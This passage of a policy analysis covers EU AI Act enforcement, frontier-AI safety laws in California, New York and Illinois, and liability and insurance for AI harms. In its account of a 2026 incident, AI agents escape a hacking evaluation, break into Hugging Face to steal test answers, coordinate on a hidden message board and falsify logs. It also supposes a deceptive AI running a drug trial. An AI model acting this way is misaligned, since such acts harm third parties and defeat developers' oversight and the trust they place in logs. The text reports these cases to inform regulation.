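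In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check figures such as computing use and test results. That criticism is fair, but the Commission had been able to compel answers for less than four months, and a fine based on a poor understanding of the facts would be easy to challenge.

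### Models that are still in testing

The incidents happened during tests, which is a harder problem for the Commission. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some lawyers disagree because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market.

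The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That could include an agent breaking into a real company, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials, so an accidental escape fits it badly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. A recital partly supports this, because it exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products might not qualify.

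The exemption also protects developers less when the model being tested is already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. For such a model, the Commission can rely on duties that plainly apply, without first having to show that they cover unreleased models.

Even then, its strongest remedy, ordering a company to withdraw a model, may be ineffective. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that the company can say it has shut that model down and is using another. He thought regulators should spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such an order would apply to the laboratory's own testing, so a company wanting to resist it would have good reason to take the argument about the exemption to the EU's Court of Justice.

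## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–2026

American states have given their officials much less power over AI developers than the European Commission has. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state fine them for breaking those rules, but it doesn't let any state official order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law, and Illinois has added a yearly outside audit.

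### Why California chose disclosure

The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. The group based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify" (Bommasani et al., 2025). A month later, Wiener amended his bill SB 53 to put new transparency duties on frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law most clearly. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislating early may lock in precautions that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose the evidence so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Contributors to the guide have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI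 and the state agency that receives incident reports, so it gives a well-informed insiders' view.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, came to a similar conclusion in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Voluntary disclosure also appeared to be getting worse. Bommasani belongs to a Stanford group that scores AI companies on transparency. CalMatters (2025) reported in December that the average score had fallen over the past year, and that only three of the 13 companies the group had studied regularly reported incidents.

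Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that disclosure isn't enough for catastrophic risks, because SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The criticism is strongest on verification, because the state doesn't test models or require audits. It has to learn of a broken promise from the company's own documents, an employee or an outsider who reads closely.

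### SB 53's duties

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework but sets no minimum standard for any of them. They include how the company sets its capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. It can weaken the framework at any time, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

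Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they may lawfully report none. A company may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

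Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. They send these summaries every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

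- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

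SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

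SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. But a product engineer who reports a danger that involves no legal violation has less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

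The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only large developers face this penalty. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would be breaking the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. Even for a company that only just counts as large, the maximum is small:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of a year's revenue

The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

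SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's release ban or yearly audit. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's law.

### New York's rewrite and Illinois's audit

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the bill's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

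Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. They also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

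New York's law partly follows California's, but the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of the system. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years naming their main owners, and must pay a share of the office's costs. A company that hasn't filed and paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

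Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's and New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording differs slightly. In California a company must say how it "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter if the new office challenges a vague framework. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

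When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling because many were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the yearly audit as the law's main advance on those of California and New York (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

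| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
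| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The Illinois penalties and effective date come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. For other incidents, a developer has three days after discovery to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. Unlike California, New York and Illinois count the time from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so it can't delay its report by investigating until it is certain.

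To keep the auditor independent, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material departures. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

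The audit covers only compliance with the statute, and the statute lets the company write its own framework, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak one. The company also chooses the auditor. Even so, an audit would give the public an outsider's account of whether the company did what it promised, which California's law doesn't provide. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California is now pursuing mandatory audits as well.

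### The December 2025 order

President Trump's December 2025 executive order aimed to limit state AI laws by having the Justice Department sue states and by putting their federal broadband funding at risk. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the lawsuits work only if the department wins in court, and the effect of the funding threat depends on how much a state needs the money.

The three states went ahead despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January, and Illinois followed in July. In February, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

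It is harder to tell whether the order made the laws milder. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, before the order, so the order can't explain that law's gaps. New York's rewrite came after the order, but Hochul gave a different reason for it, and she would have had reason to match California even without the order if she wanted to spare companies a second set of rules.

The states had left room for federal law. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California's emergency office can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. New York has a similar arrangement but requires copies of the reports. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's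 SB 53*.

### OpenAI changes its position

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 but said it would prefer federal rules. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked for fewer state requirements and warned about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The final law addressed much of that concern by reserving its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

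By July 2026 OpenAI was praising all three states. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He wanted those laws to require published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He thought federal experts, rather than states, should manage significant national security risks and carry out highly technical reviews.

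OpenAI had changed its position on audits, which it now supported as a legal requirement. Its position on national security had barely changed since 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought biological and nuclear risks were a federal matter. Uniform state laws also suit a company that sells the same model everywhere, and Lehane warned that extra provisions would create a patchwork of rules.

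OpenAI went further on 21 August, a month after disclosing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company had already adopted tighter controls, at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

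Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, which would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring tools and review committees. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier.

The strength of Kimura's argument depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If California applied them only to companies with revenue above $500 million, small start-ups would pay nothing, though he is partly concerned that the rules would later reach more companies. The immediate cost would fall on OpenAI's large rivals, which might have to match spending OpenAI had already planned. The rules could help OpenAI commercially, but they would also stop it from cutting that spending later to keep up with a less careful rival. Kimura accepted that the rules could both favour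 OpenAI and be necessary.

### A dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in a published analysis that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

The dispute is about the framework that OpenAI published in May to satisfy SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to assess every new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

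OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the May document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face incident had made prominent.

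The complaint looks strong on these facts. OpenAI didn't follow its own framework if it never assigned the tiers, and if it assigned them privately, its release reports should have summarised the results. Its best defence is probably that its Preparedness evaluations were the promised assessments under another name, but that is hard to argue for a risk those evaluations didn't cover. The penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million.

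The case also shows that developers have an incentive to make vague promises. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had promised something specific. A company that promised only to manage its risks "appropriately" would be much harder to catch. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the main choices California still has to make. An Illinois-style auditor could find out whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers, but would have little to check if the promise were vague.

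### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53's incident rules had their first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

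On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Of the four kinds of incident in the statute, the first and third require a death or an injury, and the second requires a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth, deception of the developer, comes closest. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving the company that monitors them. The deception happened during an evaluation, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke that sort of deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. It would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute gives no way to measure that.

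The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but it is a poor reason to leave out hundreds of agents attacking another company without their developer's permission, because an escape that hurts nobody is a warning that should help a government prevent a worse one. SB 53 also didn't cover the similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed.

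New York and Illinois use the same four definitions. Their 72-hour deadline would make no difference after a similar hack in 2027 if the developer concluded that the hack wasn't a critical safety incident.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is hard to confirm, but the vetoed bill's outside audits would have begun in 2026, and an auditor might have noticed weak containment. Instead, outsiders could examine only what OpenAI allowed. The researchers it let in looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

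### What California still can't see

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes this hard to find out because it exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, and doesn't require the emergency office to publish its first anonymised overview until 2027. A report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, which is a reason to keep it secret, but the number of reports would reveal very little to an attacker.

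Enforcement has been slow too. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but mentions no penalty. If the state is right that the hack wasn't reportable, Bonta can't fine OpenAI for failing to report it and would need to show another violation, such as a false statement or a failure to follow its framework.

SB 53's update mechanism is narrower than Newsom's office suggested when it responded to criticism by saying the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which start by 1 January 2027, concern only which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part that failed in the summer. New York and Illinois give their agencies the broader task of recommending any changes to the law, but their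 first reports aren't due until January 2028 and January 2029.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials should sort the reports. The legislature could start by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt. The emergency office would receive more reports of minor incidents and need staff who can recognise the important ones, but it would no longer have to rely on a company's press release to learn that a model had escaped.

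## How liability law could divide the cost of AI harm

SB 53 gives injured people no new right to sue, so most of them would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

### An injured patient's claim

Suppose a start-up builds a coding assistant on a large developer's model. A criminal uses the assistant to write ransomware, which shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her allergy record. If her family sues the large developer for negligence, the family must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her death, and that the law compensates for this kind of harm.

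Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies owe this duty even to strangers whom they foreseeably put at risk. Liability is less certain when a criminal did the harm. According to *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), most American courts will hold a company liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. Some courts require more, and states already disagree about similar claims against gun makers.

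A developer whose own safety framework lists cyberattacks among the dangers would struggle to call a cyberattack involving its model unforeseeable. It might argue instead that the criminal broke the chain of causation by getting past the model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defence only against sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a company could benefit from having weak safeguards.

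To prove a breach, the family has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Courts give great weight to industry practice, so a company that skipped a test all its rivals run would have a weak defense. But few AI precautions are that well established, and if every leading company skips a test, industry practice helps the defendant. The family may also struggle to find an expert witness because, as Ramakrishnan points out, many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them.

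He would help victims with a "malfunction" rule. If a model did something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. The rule might help the patient's family if the criminal openly asked for ransomware and got it, but it would help much less if he asked for a series of harmless-looking pieces of code.

Causation is probably the hardest part of the family's case. The family must first show that this model helped write the ransomware. The developer of a closed model may have logs, but there may be no record if the criminal downloaded an open one. The family must then connect the death to the developer's specific mistake. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the family must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. The developer could also reply that the criminal would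 otherwise have used a rival's model.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks the need to link the harm to a specific mistake is a serious obstacle for victims. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would stop a whole class of deserving victims from winning. For example, when a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many courts let a jury assume that the customer would have read and obeyed it. Ramakrishnan is right about the precedents, but the family can't know in advance whether its judge will follow them.

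The start-up may have weakened the original safeguards, so each company can blame the other. Under model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), victims of a catastrophe could collect full damages from any frontier developer in the chain. The developers would then divide the cost among themselves, and the start-up would be exempt.

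The last step is easy for this family, because the law compensates for death. It would be harder if an AI sales agent had cheated the patient out of her savings, since negligence law covers purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

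### Negligence and strict liability

Some scholars define negligence with a formula, P × L > B. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a $10 million safeguard would remove a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion loss:

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

The safeguard is worth twice its cost, so leaving it out is careless. If the safeguard cost $30 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the victims would get nothing if the loss occurred. Juries rarely have such precise figures, and for AI nobody has a reliable value for P, the probability of the loss.

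Under strict liability, the developer would pay the victims in both cases. A developer with enough money to pay them would still buy the safeguard at $10 million and refuse it at $30 million, because it compares the same two numbers. But it would also have to count the harm that no worthwhile safeguard can prevent, so it might decide not to release the model.

American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They rarely add new activities to this category, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object. Product liability is an uncertain alternative, because courts haven't settled whether software is a product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that strict product liability has become more like negligence for design defects, where victims must show that a reasonable alternative design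 existed. Product liability is also a poor fit when a model escapes during a test, since the company hasn't sold anything.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that strict liability is simpler for courts than negligence, because they wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a very technical field. He also thinks it would lead to more safety research, because negligence law requires only well-established precautions, while a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent new ones.

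Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can decide that releasing a product was itself careless, even if the company had no way to make it safer. Pennsylvania's highest court has said this about drugs that are too harmful for anyone to use.

His main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive most of the benefits of their models. Thousands of people might use a model to look up the safe dose of a common medicine, and one of them might use the answer to harm himself. If the developer had to pay for that death regardless of fault, it would have good reason to make the model refuse everyone. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to refuse this question, and a government could hardly subsidise individual answers.

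This objection is convincing for everyday harms but weaker for a model that can design a new pathogen, because most people would accept more refusals from it. The Future of Life Institute's proposal therefore applies strict liability only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, caused by models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers are also least likely to be able to pay in these cases.

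### Losses larger than the company

Consider a developer with $20 billion in assets whose model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is:

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

It would refuse to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth $1 billion a year to everyone else.

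Strict liability can make this problem worse, as Ramakrishnan explains. Suppose a different safeguard costs $150 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It prevents $500 million a year in expected losses, so a court would consider it careless to leave it out. The developer's expected yearly costs would be:

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 million | $150 million + (0.005 × $20 billion) = $250 million |
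| Negligence | $200 million | $150 million |

The developer saves money by leaving the safeguard out under strict liability, but by installing it under negligence, because a careful company then owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. In the table, the jury always clears a careful company, but the safeguard would still be worth buying as long as the company expected to win more than half the time.

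Negligence law is only a partial solution, because no threat of damages would persuade this company to spend more than $200 million. The prospect of bankruptcy may also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has already caused a huge loss and is awaiting trial may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it.

Some developers are much better able to pay than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, considers a sudden bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, so they understate what OpenAI and Anthropic could pay now. All of these companies would find a $100 billion bill far harder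 to pay.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. Insured developers would pay for some of the risk in advance through their premiums.

Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. If the developer in the example bought that much, its victims could collect $40 billion of their $100 billion in losses. With a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout, the developer's expected cost would double to $400 million a year, still far below the $1 billion in expected annual harm.

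Developers are unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily, and their existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks. Ideally, developers would jointly own one specialised insurer, which could study a few companies closely. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

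Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers judged customers' security with questionnaires and mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, so careful customers got little reward. Some of the lawyers that insurers supplied discouraged customers from writing down what had gone wrong, in case a court saw the records.

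Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, however, credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. That precaution was well understood and easy to ask for, but nobody has an equivalent for a model that deceives its developer. A specialised insurer with access to the models might learn more than one that sends out questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with laws requiring companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

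Insurance can't replace liability either, as comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) told California's expert group.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a court can't collect after a catastrophe, Weil suggests that it should charge for the danger earlier. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

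0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. That way, while it still had the money, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

Under existing law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual harm. Here the multiple is 200, and the jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

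The award also covers the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the jury would have to multiply the damages by ten to make up the difference. Weil accepts that his plan fails if catastrophes are likely to come without smaller accidents first. The plan would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need strict reporting rules.

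In a theoretical model by Chen et al., making companies pay damages greater than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society, but direct regulation can work better against extreme risks.

### A government backstop

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the limit. The public effectively bears the risk of losses above it. The arrangement helps victims only if the government pays the rest. It also gives operators no financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so preventing them depends on strict safety rules.

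Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but don't know how to do the same for a highly capable AI system. Trout suggests a version that partly answers this objection. The government would insure developers against the largest losses and charge each one according to its risk. A developer could then pay less by becoming safer, if officials could measure the change in risk.

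Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer's directors and officers personally liable if the company wrongfully caused a catastrophe and hadn't hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. They couldn't pay for the damage, but the possibility of losing their own homes would give them a reason to care about the risk beyond the company's bankruptcy.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers could face lawsuits in fifty states with different rules, and juries would decide what "reasonable care" means for a new technology. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect this uncertainty to make some developers too cautious and others not cautious enough. Even a careful company may choose an expensive settlement over risking a trial.

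Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, argues that the threat of lawsuits could badly damage American innovation. He notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all had some legal protection from them. Vaccines are the best example for developers. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that protecting manufacturers revived the vaccine market, partly stabilised prices and led to new vaccines. However, American regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and injured patients can claim from a public fund. AI developers would be asking for protection without either condition.

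Developers also object to paying for harm their users cause. This objection is persuasive when the model provides an ordinary skill. If a model teaches someone to program and he later steals from a digital wallet, few people would blame the developer. The objection is less persuasive when the developer knew that its model gave unusual help to criminals and could have prevented this at little expense.

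Liability threatens open-weight developers most, because they can't withdraw a model or see who is using it. The Future of Life Institute would make them strictly liable, for five years after release, for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a modified version. A cautious company might then never publish weights, and independent researchers would lose models they can study. But without any liability, developers could publish weights to avoid responsibility, since victims would find it harder to trace the harm. Negligence law is a reasonable compromise because a court can ask whether the benefits of publishing a particular model justified the danger.

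Finally, Ball doubts that the threat of a lawsuit does much to prevent catastrophes, because he thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. He therefore suggests that developers accept a central regulator in return for full protection from liability or firm limits on it. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could write best practices, and any company that met them would be protected. A start-up with a different approach could ignore them and defend itself in court if sued.

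### What following a standard should be worth

Both of Ball's bargains create safe harbours, and their effect depends on how much weight a court must give to compliance. Suppose an official standard requires tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer passes them all, but one of its researchers suspects that the model can help people sabotage railway signals, which the standard doesn't cover. Fixing the flaw would cost $10 million and remove a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. The developer does nothing, and a train crashes.

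| Weight of compliance | Outcome in court | Effect on the company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | The victims lose, even if they have the researcher's warning | It saves $10 million by ignoring the danger |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The victims lose unless they prove carelessness, for example with the warning | It has a reason to fix the danger if the warning is likely to come out |
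| Evidence | The jury weighs the passed tests against whatever the victims can show | It has the strongest reason to fix the danger, and the least certainty |

Under a full defence, a company has no financial reason to look for dangers that the regulator missed. This is a serious drawback for AI, because developers know far more about their models than any official does.

But liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. Victims' lawyers can use a researcher's written warning as evidence, and it may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will investigate and disclose less, while society depends on them to discover how dangerous their models are. A presumption doesn't solve this, because a company could keep its protection by making sure nobody wrote the warning down.

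Legislators could reduce the problem by withdrawing protection from a company that knew, or should have known, about a danger the standard didn't cover. Including "should have known" would stop a company from benefiting by choosing not to look. Ramakrishnan would also impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and report harm it had caused, or that hadn't hired independent evaluators. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest safe harbours for researchers, which could help reveal dangers without excusing the developer.

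American courts already treat compliance with standards as evidence, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe compliance as usually "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. This is the best rule for now, because AI companies still write most of the standards.

A presumption would make more sense once an independent body sets the tests and runs them on the model itself. It would make lawsuits more predictable for careful companies while still allowing victims to win. A full defence would require a regulator that examined each model closely and updated its rules as fast as the technology changed. Even then, some approved models would cause harm, and the victims would bear the cost unless the legislature created a compensation fund, as Congress did for vaccines.

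## Liability in courts and legislatures, 2022–2026

On 28 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed two directives on harm from software and AI. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's carelessness had injured them, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other directive rewrote the EU's product liability law to cover software, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, so American judges are working out the rules in lawsuits over suicides and shootings.

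### The directive the EU dropped

Under the AI Liability Directive, victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault. The main change concerned causation. A victim normally has to show how a company's mistake led an AI system to produce a particular output, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that link once the victim established three things:

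1. The company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty in the AI Act.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
3. The output, or the system's failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

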